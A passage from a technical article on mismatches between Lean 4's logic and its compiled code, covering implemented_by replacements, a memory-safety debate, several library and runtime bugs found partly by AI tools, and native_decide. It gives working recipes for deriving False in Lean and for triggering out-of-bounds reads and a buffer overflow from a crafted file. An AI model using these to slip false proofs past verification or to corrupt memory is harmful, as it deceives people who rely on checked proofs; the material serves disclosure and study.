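  | bill :: bills => payAll (withdraw balance bill) bills
```

We can prove `payAll balance bills ≤ balance` by induction on the list. The two sides are equal when there are no bills, and by `withdraw_le`, no bill raises the balance. In the logic, `payAll 100 [30, 20]` is 50, but the compiled program gets 130 after the first bill and 150 after the second.

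The new file has no attribute for a reviewer to notice, and the compiler translates `payAll` exactly as written. The error comes from the imported function, `withdraw`, and would also occur if the project used `withdraw`'s library only through other libraries. In Yoshida's mismatch, `Array.any`, which tests whether any element satisfies a condition, likewise calls `Array.anyM` and inherited a wrong bounds check from its implementation.

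In *Lean's TCB for executable programs* (Rute, 2023), Jason Rute thought that such replacements were probably one of the biggest areas of trust in a compiled program. Mario Carneiro replied that the other items, such as the correctness of the compilers, were also very complicated to ensure, and that replacements are at least easy to list. He also counted replacements among the few items that people could hope to eliminate, given unlimited effort. Some replacements can be proved equal to the original, others can only be proved to satisfy a weaker relation to it, and others require reasoning about Lean's runtime.

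### Reading past the end of an array

A wrong balance is still a natural number, and the rest of the program handles it as one. A mismatch can do more damage when the compiler has left out a safety check because of a proof. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, gave an example, which looks like this in current notation:

```
def six := 6
@[implemented_by six] def zero := 0
#eval #[1, 2, 3][zero]'(by decide)
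```

The last line reads the element at position `zero` and supplies a proof that the position lies within the array. The kernel unfolds `zero` to 0, compares it with the array's size of 3, and accepts the proof. The compiler then erases the proof, and the compiled code gets 6 from `six` and reads position 6 of the three-element array.

Carneiro wrote the access with `Array.get`, which LeanSearch lists as deprecated since February 2025, but the indexing notation also omits the runtime check. In docs.rs' *lean-sys 0.0.9*, a Rust version of Lean's C header, the function `lean_array_get` compares the index with the size before reading. `lean_array_fget`, which is for accesses with a proof, reads the memory location directly and then increases the reference count of whatever it finds there.

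The word at position 6 could be anything. If it looks like a directly stored number, the program returns a meaningless value. If it looks like a pointer, the program tries to update a reference count at that address, which can overwrite unrelated data or crash the program. This out-of-range read is undefined behaviour in C, meaning that the language places no limits on what the program does.

Such reads have caused crashes. In *Array Index in eval*, Böving (2023) used `#eval` to read position 3 of an array of three strings. There is no valid proof that 3 is in bounds, and he expected Lean to refuse. Instead, Lean evaluated the expression and crashed the language server, the background process that checks code for the editor.

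If Carneiro had written `#[1, 2, 3][zero]!`, which needs no proof, the compiled code would have compared the index 6 with the array size 3, reported an error and returned a default value. This mismatch makes the access with a proof more dangerous than the one without.

The `withdraw` function from the bank example can cause the same fault in code that uses its result as an array position. If `i` is a valid position, `withdraw_le` proves that `withdraw i k` is valid too, but the compiled program reads position `i + k`, which may lie past the end of the array.

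### Effects behind a pure type

Compiled code can also return the right value and do something else besides. Lean's library has several debugging functions that work this way. `dbgTrace` takes a message and a delayed computation. In the logic it just runs the computation, but its C implementation prints the message first. It has an ordinary type, so any safe function may call it:

```
def withdrawTraced (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
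  dbgTrace s!"withdrew {amount}" fun _ => balance - amount
```

The same proof still establishes the bound, and the compiled function respects it because its results match the definition's on every input. But the program also writes each withdrawal to its error output, and no theorem about `withdrawTraced` can describe that. `rfl` proves that the function equals a version with a different message or none. `dbgSleep`, which pauses the program, also has an ordinary type. A foreign function in a library could likewise send the balance over a network.

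Because the compiler treats such functions as pure, the effect may also not happen. In *lean_dbg_trace*, a discussion started by Rossel (2023), Carneiro posted a program that traced three computations, one of which produced a value `y` that the program never used. The compiler removed that computation, so the output contained only the other two messages. Traces like this are useful for finding out what the compiler optimizes away, but a bank's program that logged transactions this way could lose entries.

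Lean's library is stricter about effects that influence a result. The safe function `dbgTraceIfShared` prints a message if an object has more than one reference, then returns the object. `isExclusiveUnsafe` returns much the same information as a Boolean and is unsafe.

In October 2023, safe code could still get around this rule. Internally, an `IO` action is a function that takes a token representing the state of the outside world. The token's type was not opaque, so anyone could supply the value `()` as a token. Carneiro used this to define a plain `Bool` that was true if a random byte was at least 128, without using `unsafe` or a replacement of his own. Kim Morrison responded with a change that made the type opaque, so safe code could no longer produce a token.

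### An opaque withdraw

In the bank example, the programmer could also have left out the logical definition:

```
@[implemented_by withdrawImpl]
opaque withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat
```

The program still prints 130, but it no longer violates a theorem, because the kernel cannot unfold `withdraw` and so the proof of `withdraw_le` fails. Adding `:= balance - amount` to the declaration would not make the proof work. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Definitions*, such a value only demonstrates that the type has a member and "plays no further role". Henrik Böving explained in *What does `opaque` do?* (Jiang, 2024) that this demonstration separates an opaque constant from an axiom. An axiom needs no such evidence and can make the logic inconsistent.

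With the opaque version, one can still prove that `payAll balance bills ≤ balance`, but the theorem needs the hypothesis that `withdraw b a ≤ b` for all `b` and `a`. Readers can see this hypothesis and test whether the compiled code satisfies it. With the ordinary definition, the assumption that the compiled code agrees with the definition does not appear in any theorem.

An opaque constant also blocks the zero-and-six example, because Lean cannot prove that an opaque `zero` is less than 3 and therefore rejects the array access. Carneiro thought that an opaque constant could break memory safety only if its implementation did not behave like a pure function. Suppose `pick : Unit → Nat` is opaque and, like the earlier `roll`, returns a random number:

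```
if h : pick () < a.size then a[pick ()] else 0
```

Here `h` is a valid proof for the array access, but in the compiled program the first call may return 2 and the second 900. The implementation must also return a genuine value of its type. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used `unsafeCast` to implement an opaque natural number as a negative integer, so the compiled value violates even facts that hold for all natural numbers.

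### Is Lean memory-safe?

The zero-and-six example comes from an argument between Carneiro and Mac Malone on 21 and 22 October 2023. Carneiro had called Lean a memory-safe language, in which safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour. Malone answered that this is false if "safe code" means everything not marked `unsafe`, because a programmer can put memory-unsafe code behind an opaque constant. Malone found the claim more plausible if safe code also excludes `extern`, `implemented_by` and metaprogramming (Lean code that generates or alters other code), but didn't consider this an especially strong guarantee because so much code uses these features.

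Carneiro compared Lean to Rust, whose compiler rules out memory errors except in blocks marked `unsafe`, so a reviewer can concentrate on those blocks instead of auditing the whole program. He thought Lean could offer the same benefit if people treated a few more features as synonyms of `unsafe`. He was sure `extern` was one of them, but at first thought `implemented_by` was dangerous only together with `reduceBool`, the mechanism behind `native_decide` at the time. When Malone asked what that had to do with memory, Carneiro conceded that `implemented_by` was enough by itself and posted the example.

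Klabnik's *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees?* gives the comparison some support. Ruby programs can call extensions that write to arbitrary memory, but if such a program crashes, people blame the extension or the Ruby implementation, not the Ruby code.

Malone's main objection was that, unlike Rust, Lean doesn't enforce the marking. He described how a metaprogram could overwrite the compiler's stored code for a function, which has the effect of `implemented_by` without the attribute. Carneiro considered the metaprogram itself the warning sign. He wanted to prevent accidental errors in teams, not to stop malicious people. He also mentioned `plutonium`, a joke Rust library that hides the word `unsafe` from readers. Malone pointed out that the code still carries the marking when it reaches Rust's compiler.

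Carneiro replied that Lean has an internal marking too, and that the kernel rejects any definition that needs the marking but lacks it. But as Malone said, that marking concerns what the logic permits, not memory safety. In the zero-and-six example, for instance, the kernel accepts the definitions without any `unsafe` marking, and the program still reads outside the array. Rust requires `unsafe` for an array access without a bounds check.

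The example supports Carneiro on a different point, because a reviewer can find the `implemented_by` attribute that the fault depends on by searching the project and its dependencies. A fault hidden in a dependency doesn't make Lean worse than Rust here, since a Rust library can also wrap a faulty unsafe block in a safe function.

His claim that every method he knew of for breaking memory safety came with some warning sign is harder to reconcile with his own random `Bool` from earlier in the discussion. A function that drew a new random number on each call could probably have caused the same out-of-range read as `pick`, with no attribute and no metaprogramming, and a search for marked features would have missed it. Morrison's change addressed this library bug, and the bug is not evidence that Lean still has such a gap.

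By the end the two were closer. Carneiro agreed "at some level" that Lean does not rigorously check memory safety and that this had not been a priority. He maintained that the core language is memory-safe as far as anyone knows, so one could treat every departure from it as unsafe and then make exceptions for features that are safe in all uses. Rust had needed something similar for its `no_mangle` attribute, which can make the linker confuse two functions with the same name. Nothing in the attribute's name suggested danger, but Rust's check for unsafe code looks for it too.

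Malone wanted a separate keyword for memory-unsafe code, which might eventually let programmers prove in Lean that a particular use is safe. Carneiro expected such proofs to be extremely difficult, because they would need a model of Lean's runtime inside Lean.

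## Which mismatches have been found in Lean's own library and runtime?

Lean's own library, compiler and runtime have also contained accidental mismatches, unlike the deliberate ones in the bank program and the zero-and-six example. Users reported four of them between October 2025 and the late summer of 2026. Two were wrong replacements, one was an error in the compiler's optimizer, and one was an overflow in the code that allocates memory.

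### A sum that came out as zero

A fold goes through an array and combines its elements one after another. This one adds them up, starting from 0:

```
#[1, 2, 3].foldl (· + ·) 0 (stop := 5)
```

The optional argument `stop` of `Array.foldl` sets the position at which the fold ends, normally the array's size. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) gives an example in which `stop` is 5 but the array has only three elements. `rfl` proves that the result is 6, while compiled code returns 0.

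The fault was in `Array.foldlM`, the version of the fold that allows effects at each step and that `Array.foldl` relies on. Its `implemented_by` attribute names `Array.foldlMUnsafe`. If `stop` is too large, the logical definition clamps it to the array's size and so adds all three numbers, but `Array.foldlMUnsafe` returned the starting value. For `foldr`, which works from the right, both versions seemed to clamp.

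Most programs never set `stop`, so they never ran into this mismatch, but a program could easily do so by accident. Suppose it adds up a day's hourly readings with `stop := 24`, and one day a reading is missing. By the theorem, the result should be the sum of the 23 readings, but the compiled program returns 0. The release notes for version 4.28.0 describe the mismatch as "only exploitable through `native_decide`" (Lean, 2026). Using it to prove a false statement does require `native_decide`, but the program returns the wrong total without any tactic.

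cmlsharp filed the mismatch as issue 11773 on 22 December 2025, and Henrik Böving posted a fix, #11774, less than an hour after the first message. It covers three array types, because Lean has separate types for arrays of bytes and of floating-point numbers.

The next morning a user called GasStationManager reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found a crash in the version that fixed the wrong number. It occurred when the fold's `start` position was at or beyond the end of the array but still below `stop`, such as a `start` of 4 and a `stop` of 5 in a three-element array. The loop probably counted upwards until it reached the clamped end, 3, so a loop that started at 4 had already passed that point and kept reading memory beyond the array.

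GasStationManager's report became issue 11778. According to the release notes, change #11779 corrects an oversight in #11772, an earlier change to the compiled version of `Array.foldlM`. #11779 is presumably the fix for the crash. All three changes reached users in Lean 4.28.0 on 17 February 2026.

The discussion left some doubt about what the fixed code would return. cmlsharp understood the fix to make both versions return the starting value, and could not find another language that did this. In a brief survey, Rust, Haskell, OCaml and Go raised an error, while Scala, F#, Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Elixir clamped. However, the crash is hard to reconcile with cmlsharp's reading, because code that returned the starting value whenever `stop` was too large would not have read the array at all.

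cmlsharp would have preferred folds that take no positions. A program would first cut a slice out of the array, and the slicing function would deal with bad positions once for everybody. Böving answered that creating a slice allocates memory unless the compiler manages to optimize it away. Under the present design, each function that takes `start` and `stop` has to handle bad positions itself, and a function with a replacement has to do it twice. The wrong bounds check that Yoshida found in `Array.anyM` in 2023 was a fault of the same sort.

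### A slice that returned the whole string

`String.Pos.Raw.extract` takes a string and two positions and returns the part between them. A raw position is a number of bytes, with no proof that it lies inside the string. Trail of Bits, a security company, asked for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives the empty string, but native code returned the entire string. With `native_decide`, this mismatch was enough to produce a mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

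The function's compiled code also had a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory that the runtime has already released. According to the notes for the second release candidate of version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), this too happened with gigantic slice limits.

One mistake in the C code could explain both symptoms. Positions are natural numbers, so C code receives a very large one as a pointer and needs a special case for it. If that case returned its input string unchanged, the result would be wrong. The runtime could also free the string too early if the string was borrowed and the code didn't call `lean_inc` before returning it.

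Trail of Bits found the problem while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review skill, a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent. The developer hargoniX opened a fix for the memory fault, #14687, about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged into Lean roughly three hours after the report. The function was then safe to call but still disagreed with its definition until another developer, Rob23oba, fixed the mismatch in #14717, five days after the report.

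The second fix also added a faster C function for `String.extract`. Like the function that reads a byte without a bounds check, it relies on callers having proved that the positions are valid.

All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault. Trail of Bits described it publicly in September 2026, but Lean (2026) lists both fixes for the first release candidate of 4.34.0, dated 10 August. Lean's developers must therefore have had the report by early August.

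An older discussion shows how code for invalid positions can escape attention. In *the way String.extract handles invalid byte positions*, Cha (2024) evaluated `"ㄱㄴㄷ".extract 0 1` and got the whole string back. The Lean Language Reference explains that positions count bytes. Each of these Korean letters takes three bytes, so position 1 is inside the first letter. Cha thought it would be better to return only that letter. Sebastian Ullrich replied that, without further motivation, the rule was "garbage in, garbage out".

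Cha's results came only from `#eval`, so they are not evidence of a mismatch. Ullrich's rule is reasonable for an ordinary library, whose users can avoid invalid positions. But Lean's logical definition assigns a result even to invalid positions, and theorems can use that result, so the compiled code has to return the same one, even if it is meaningless.

### A subtraction that lost its sign

Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported a wrong result from a single line of arithmetic:

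```
def danger : UInt64 := UInt64.ofNat UInt64.size - 1
```

`UInt64.size` is 2^64, which wraps around to 0 as a `UInt64`. Subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around the other way, to the largest value:

0 − 1 = 2^64 − 1 = 18446744073709551615

The kernel confirmed this result, but the compiled code gave 1. Irving was using the second release candidate of Lean 4.25.0.

Böving reduced the problem to the function `fun x => 0 - x`. With `x` equal to 1, the compiled program returned 1, as if the compiler had replaced `0 - x` with `x`. Compilers often simplify `x - 0` or `0 + x` to `x`. Applying such a rule to the wrong side of a subtraction would cause this error, though the actual mistake in Lean's compiler may have been different.

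No replacement caused the wrong answer, not even the C implementation of `UInt64` subtraction. A reviewer who read every `implemented_by` and `extern` in the project would have found nothing wrong. The inputs are also much more ordinary than a slice at a gigantic position, since programs commonly negate numbers.

Irving posted his report on 31 October 2025, and Böving had a fix, #11042, in less than five hours. On 19 November Irving confirmed that the first release candidate of Lean 4.26.0 no longer had the problem.

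Irving said that the unit tests of his interval arithmetic library had caught the bug and, before that, a `UInt64` miscompilation. Böving thought the bug was easy to find because `0 - x` was enough to trigger it. Irving objected that this confused finding a bug with confirming it. He has a point, because the short example is obvious only to someone who already knows where to look. Both agreed that it would be a good idea to fuzz the code generator, which means running it on many automatically generated programs and looking for wrong results.

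### Fuzzing a verified compression library

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, the widely used C library for data compression. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct. One of its main theorems states that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original.

In April 2026 a blogger tested lean-zip and described the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The blogger also removed the optional bindings to the original C library, leaving Lean code for the compression formats DEFLATE and gzip and the archive formats ZIP and tar.

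A Claude agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They fed generated inputs to six parts of the library:

- extraction of ZIP archives
- gzip decompression
- raw DEFLATE decompression
- extraction of tar archives
- extraction of compressed tar archives
- compression

The agent built versions of the program that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour while running. It also used tools that search C code for suspicious patterns, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, starting from 359 sample files, and found four inputs that crashed it.

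The most serious problem was in Lean's runtime. A C function called `lean_alloc_sarray` reserves memory for byte arrays and other arrays of unboxed values. For a byte array with room for *n* bytes, it reserved 24 + *n* bytes, because the object's header takes 24. The sum is a 64-bit number, so it wraps around once it reaches 2^64. For the largest possible *n*:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23

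The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, less than the header alone needs, and treated the result as a buffer of 2^64 − 1 bytes. For byte arrays, only the 24 largest values of *n* cause this. Testing with random sizes would almost never hit one, but fuzzers and attackers tend to try extreme values early.

A Lean program could reach the faulty code by reading a file:

```
def main : IO Unit := do
  let h ← IO.FS.Handle.mk "hello.txt" .read
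  let _ ← h.read (0 - 1)
```

The argument of `h.read` is the maximum number of bytes to read, stored as an unsigned machine integer, so `0 - 1` wraps around to the largest value. Given that value, the runtime reserves a tiny buffer and copies the file into it, overwriting neighbouring memory with whatever doesn't fit. The file determines how much memory is overwritten and with what, which is dangerous if the file comes from an attacker. The C function that returns random bytes had the same flaw.

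A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains. lean-zip's archive parser passed this size to `h.read` without comparing it with the actual size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with the largest possible size recorded as a file's compressed size triggered the overflow.

The same missing check caused a separate denial of service. When an archive's stated size was several exabytes, the sum did not wrap around, so the runtime tried to reserve that much memory and stopped the program with an out-of-memory error. `unzip` avoids this by checking the stated size first. No proof was wrong here either, because lean-zip's parser had no theorems, even before the blogger removed those about other code.

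The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to the nightly build of 11 April 2026. Version 4.28.1 came out three days later, and its only fix was #13392, which corrected the overflow (Lean, 2026). The runtime now checks the arithmetic wherever it reserves memory, so an overflow stops the program instead of corrupting its data. The malicious archive should now produce an out-of-memory error, much as the archive that claims several exabytes does.

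This case is not strictly a mismatch, because `h.read` is an opaque `IO` action and the logic contains no definition that would give a different result. No theorem about it was false. But a theorem about other parts of the program can still fail at run time if the overflow overwrites the data those parts use.

### Did the proof fail?

The blogger found a bug in Lean's runtime but no error in the proven code, and admitted this at the end of the article. In *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a Hacker News discussion that bumbledraven (2026) started, a reader called ctmnt found the article's title odd because it suggests that the bug was in the proven program. ctmnt considered the runtime bug interesting but didn't think it justified the title.

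The objection is correct about the proof, because the theorem concerns compression and decompression, and neither returned a wrong result. Lean's developers fixed the overflow, which required no change to lean-zip or its proofs. In June 2026, slides by Lean's developers still presented lean-zip as code that an AI had proved correct. The slides showed a newer form of the theorem, in which the caller sets the maximum output size, previously fixed at one gigabyte.

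The blogger has a better case if "this program" means the executable, because anyone who opened a malicious archive with it risked memory corruption, whichever component was at fault. But Lean had not proved the executable correct, since the theorem covers neither the runtime nor the archive parser. The article therefore wrongly described the stripped code as purely verified, and the error matters because both problems started with a number that the unverified parser did not check.

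The fuzzers found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip: no buffer overflows, use of freed memory, out-of-bounds array reads or undefined behaviour. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. The blogger compared this result with Csmith, a research project that tested compilers with randomly generated C programs. The project found errors in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

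The proofs' contribution to this result is less clear. The archive parser had no theorems, and the fuzzers found no memory corruption in its code either, apart from what the runtime caused. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory automatically whether or not a program has a specification, and this alone prevents most of the errors the tools were designed to detect. Measuring what the proofs added would require a comparable Lean library without proofs.

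The experiment also did little to test the theorem itself. The tools detect crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a mismatch that made decompression return the wrong bytes without crashing.

### Four causes

The faults occurred at different levels of the system, and a check that works at one level may be useless at another.

| Fault | Where it was | Attribute that leads there | What could have caught it |
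|---|---|---|---|
| `Array.foldl` | Lean code written as a faster version | `implemented_by` | A proof that both versions agree on arrays that fit in memory |
| `String.Pos.Raw.extract` | C code written as a faster version | `extern` | Tests that compare the C function with the definition |
| `UInt64` subtraction | The compiler's optimizer | None | Fuzzing of the code generator, or a verified compiler |
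| `lean_alloc_sarray` | Memory allocation in the runtime | `extern`, on the function that calls it | Checked arithmetic, or tests with extreme sizes |

cmlsharp suggested the proof in the first row, and repeated the suggestion after the crash. It might have prevented both problems, because the compiled fold would have needed a proof that each position it read lay within the array. Such a proof cannot help with the string function, which is C code. For the subtraction error, even a proof about every replacement in the library would have made no difference.

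### Later faults

The second release candidate of Lean 4.34.0, dated 21 August 2026, fixed two more runtime problems. One is the reference count overflow mentioned earlier, #14838. According to the Lean project, it could also corrupt memory in the official kernel, which runs on the same runtime, and an attacker could have used this to prove `False`. An independent kernel such as nanoda, which is written in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime, was not affected.

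The other concerns GMP, the library for arithmetic on large integers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used 6.1.2 until #14833 made 6.3.0 the minimum version. A GMP bug can affect both the kernel and compiled programs, but kernels that do not use GMP would catch it.

Version 4.28.0 also fixed a bug in `Name.beq`, which compares the names Lean uses for declarations. The one-line entry in the release notes doesn't give the cause, so the fix is hard to classify.

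### How common are such faults?

The four cases show that mismatches happen in practice. They occurred in basic operations on arrays, strings and integers in a widely used library. Two had been present for a long time. The string fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the allocation fault affected every version of Lean 4.

We can't calculate an error rate from these mismatches because nobody has counted how many replacements in Lean's library are correct. The list also omits Yoshida's `Array.anyM`, the wrong result from `withPtrEq` on types, and Irving's earlier `UInt64` bug. The 105.8 million executions of lean-zip don't provide a rate for ordinary use, because fuzzers choose inputs to reach unusual code and derive many of them from earlier inputs.

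Most of these reports came within a year, which may reflect more searching rather than a decline in Lean's quality. AI tools found the string fault, the allocation fault and the crash in the repaired fold, and such tools have made old code much easier to search. The types of fault reported may also depend on how people searched. Tools that detect memory errors will mostly find memory errors, while a function that returns a wrong number without an error can go unnoticed until somebody compares it with its definition.

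Three of the four faults needed an out-of-range position or an enormous number. An ordinary program may run for years without encountering such an input, so most users were probably never affected. Software that reads untrusted files is more exposed because an attacker can choose the input. In lean-zip's case, 156 bytes were enough to trigger the fault.

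## When does a runtime mismatch become a false theorem?

The `foldl` and string mismatches gave running programs wrong results, but an ordinary proof never depends on the compiled code of the functions it mentions. Tactics run as compiled code, but the kernel checks every proof they produce, so a mismatch inside a tactic can make the tactic fail or build a proof that the kernel rejects. `native_decide` removes this protection because it uses the result of running a compiled program as a premise of the proof.

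### A contradiction in three lines

Suppose that the logical definition of a function `f` gives `x` for the input `a`, while its compiled code gives `y`. Lean can then prove three statements:

1. `f a = x`, because the kernel unfolds the logical definition.
2. `f a = y`, because `native_decide` runs the compiled code.
3. `x ≠ y`, because the kernel compares the two values.

The first two statements imply `x = y`, which contradicts the third. For the bank program, the derivation looks like this:

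```
theorem by_kernel : withdraw 100 30 = 70 := rfl
theorem by_running : withdraw 100 30 = 130 := by native_decide
theorem contradiction : False :=
  absurd (by_kernel.symm.trans by_running) (by decide)
```

Trail of Bits used a wrong string slice to prove `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, so they then used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. They stressed that the kernel was not at fault.

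A mismatch can also arise without an attribute. Irving derived `False` in the same way from the subtraction that lost its sign because of an error in the compiler's optimizer. The first line can also be an existing theorem instead of a calculation. For example, `withdraw_le` proves that `withdraw 100 30` is at most 100, and `native_decide` proves that it is not.

`native_decide` only proves statements that a program can test and that contain no free variables, so a mismatch can produce a false theorem only if it changes the answer to such a test. A replacement that differs only in being slow, or in printing a message as `withdrawTraced` does, leaves the answer the same.

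An honest user could also prove something false without deriving `False`. Suppose a mathematician uses `native_decide` to check a million cases of a conjecture, and a mismatch makes the one counterexample pass. The resulting theorem is false, but nobody has a reason to look for a contradiction.

### Every implemented_by as an axiom

In October 2023, Carneiro remarked that under native evaluation "every implemented_by is effectively an axiom". For the bank program, the attribute has the same effect as this assumption:

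```
axiom withdraw_eq : withdraw = withdrawImpl
```

The assumption is false, so it leads to a contradiction. `native_decide` uses it for only one computation at a time, but one input on which the functions differ is enough to derive the contradiction. An `extern` attribute involves a similar assumption, although Lean cannot state it as an equation.

Some such assumptions are harmless. If `withdraw` is an opaque constant, `native_decide` can still prove `withdraw 100 30 = 130`, but the logic contains no definition that would give 70, so the proof only settles a value that was undetermined. This works only if the implementation always returns the same output for the same input. Carneiro made his remark about an opaque Boolean whose implementation returned a random value, so no single value could match every run. He considered the resulting proof of `False` his own fault because he had chosen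 an unsound implementation.

The axiom report for a theorem names every written axiom the theorem uses, but not the `implemented_by` attributes it relies on, which may be in libraries the user has never read. The Lean Language Reference warns that general use of native evaluation makes the correctness of every such replacement in the imported libraries part of the trusted code base.

### A random number proves False

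Native evaluation originally relied on `Lean.reduceBool`. In the logic it was an opaque function from Booleans to Booleans, but when it was applied to a named constant, the kernel ran that constant's compiled code and substituted the result. The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` then stated that the constant was equal to that result.

In *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang 2025), Kyle Miller explained how `native_decide` used these parts to prove a proposition `p`. The tactic defined an auxiliary Boolean that tests `p`, then built a lemma deriving `p` from `ofReduceBool` and the claim that the Boolean evaluates to true. The kernel ran the test when it checked the lemma. If the kernel accepted the lemma, the tactic used it as the proof.

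Carneiro's example from 10 October 2023 used `reduceBool` without the axiom. It started from a plain `Bool` with no attribute, here called `coin`, that is true if a random byte is at least 128:

```
theorem tails : Lean.reduceBool coin = false := rfl
theorem heads : Lean.reduceBool coin = true := rfl
theorem contradiction : False := nomatch tails.symm.trans heads
```

The kernel ran `coin` once for each theorem. Each run had an even chance of returning the value its theorem needed, so the file compiled about one time in four. Both theorems were about `reduceBool coin` rather than `coin`, so the proof did not need `ofReduceBool`, and `#print axioms` reported that the contradiction depended on no axioms.

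Carneiro later defined a soundness bug as a proof of `False` that the kernel accepts with no axioms beyond the three standard ones. His example met this definition. He first suggested making `reduceBool` an axiom, but Kim Morrison pointed out that it has to be computable. Morrison's change, #2654, instead made `reduceBool` depend on a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. This axiom would appear in the axiom report whenever a proof used native evaluation.

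The first version of the new axiom stated `False`, from which anything can be proved, and Carneiro soon wrote that "the robots" had discovered this. Morrison corrected it to `True`, as Tomas Skrivan had already suggested. An axiom that states `True` adds nothing to the logic, so its only purpose is to show up in axiom reports. James Hanson (2026) noticed in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* that a daily check of Mathlib permitted this axiom. The check would still have caught a `native_decide` proof, because it did not permit `ofReduceBool`.

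Until September 2025, `#print axioms` did not follow references from one axiom to another, so the report for a `native_decide` proof could list `ofReduceBool` and omit `trustCompiler`. Change #8842 fixed this, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0 (2025-09-15)* (2025). The bug probably explains why Wieser's report for `ohno` contained only one axiom.

### Reading a counter that changes

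The new axiom did not stop safe code from supplying `()` as the token for the state of the world, which was the other cause of the random-number proof. Morrison's change to make the token's type opaque either never reached users or was later undone. In May 2025, Lean's source still defined the type as `Unit`, with a note to make it opaque.

In the discussion that Rute started that month, Robin Arnez used this gap to read Lean's heartbeat counter, which measures how much work Lean has done. Rute's simplest version, from July, was essentially:

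```
example : False := by
  let beats (x : Nat) : Nat :=
    let .ok _ s := IO.mkRef 0 ()
    let .ok n _ := IO.getNumHeartbeats s
    n
  have : beats 0 ≠ beats 1 := by native_decide
  simp [beats] at this
```

The function `beats` ignores its argument, creates a mutable variable, and returns the counter. In the logic, `beats 0` and `beats 1` are equal, and `simp` proves it. In the compiled program, the counter has advanced by the time of the second call, so `native_decide` proves that they differ. The example contains no new axiom or attribute and, unlike the random number example, doesn't depend on chance.

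When an earlier version stopped working in July, Rute thought the developers had fixed the problem. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at inlining, and Rute restored the contradiction by adding an unused argument.

Change #9631 closed the gap by making the token's type opaque, so `()` is no longer a valid token. The change reached users in October 2025, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.24.0 (2025-10-14)* (2025). Eric Wieser had checked that the counter example needs `()`, because `native_decide` does not accept a statement with a free variable in its place. Cameron Zwarich said the change also fixed the random-number example, whose axiom report now always includes `sorryAx`. Presumably Lean reports a type error at the `()` and substitutes that axiom for it.

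The change may not have solved every problem of this kind. Parth Shastri warned that `ST`, a related type for computations with mutable state, was also problematic. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Carneiro argued that an opaque token is not enough as long as an `IO` action is a function. A program can keep an old token and reuse it. In the logic this returns the world to its earlier state, but the compiled code ignores the token and continues from the current state.

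### What the 2026 axioms show

By 2025, Lean's axiom report showed that a proof used native evaluation, but not where or for what. Carneiro complained that the report didn't distinguish a use of `ofReduceBool` by the `bv_decide` tactic, which many people considered trustworthy, from any other use. To show this, he redefined `bv_decide` to return a false theorem proved with his `lie_eq` trick. The report for the resulting proof of `False` listed only `ofReduceBool`, as it would have for a proof by the original `bv_decide`.

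Change #12217, which Breitner announced in February 2026, gives each native computation its own axiom. It reached users in March, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026). Clicking the axiom's name in the editor jumps to where the tactic ran.

For `by_running`, the axiom states that the test `withdraw 100 30 = 130` gives true. This is much more informative than `trustCompiler`, because a reader can see exactly what the proof assumes. Here the reader can even refute the assumption with `rfl`. That check isn't practical when the computation is too long for the kernel, which is the usual reason for using `native_decide`.

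The new design should also help external checkers, which could not check the older proofs because they had no access to the compiler. `lean4checker` rejected the random-number example for this reason, and it rejected a correct use of `reduceBool` with the same error. Morrison was content with the rejection, while Carneiro thought the checker should accept such a proof and report the axiom. The computation is now an ordinary axiom, so a checker can assume it and check the rest of the proof, but it still cannot verify that the axiom is true.

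The report still doesn't show which replacements ran. The axiom for `by_running` contains `withdraw` but not `withdrawImpl`, and it would look the same if the attribute named a different function that also returned 130. An axiom about `payAll` would not contain `withdraw` either. The report can also omit false axioms used to prove a `csimp` theorem.

The compiler can apply `csimp` theorems without leaving a trace in the code it stores, as Carneiro explained in the discussion that Meiburg started. Someone who examines only the finished files therefore cannot identify everything a native proof depended on.

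### Should Lean users accept native_decide?

Mathlib does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. Its continuous integration, the automatic checks on each contribution, did not enforce this rule in May 2025, when Rothgang proposed a linter. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax* now has an option that flags the tactic as disallowed. Miller and Wieser favoured checking axioms as well, because the tactic can be written in several ways, such as `decide +native`. A search for the tactic's name would also have missed Carneiro's random-number proof, which called `reduceBool` directly.

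The dispute predates the linter. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022) that he deeply regretted adding `reduceBool` and wanted Mathlib to ban it. He had meant it for users who accept a large trusted code base, as users of many software verification tools do. He feared that malicious users could exploit compiler bugs to insert invalid proofs into a large collaborative project.

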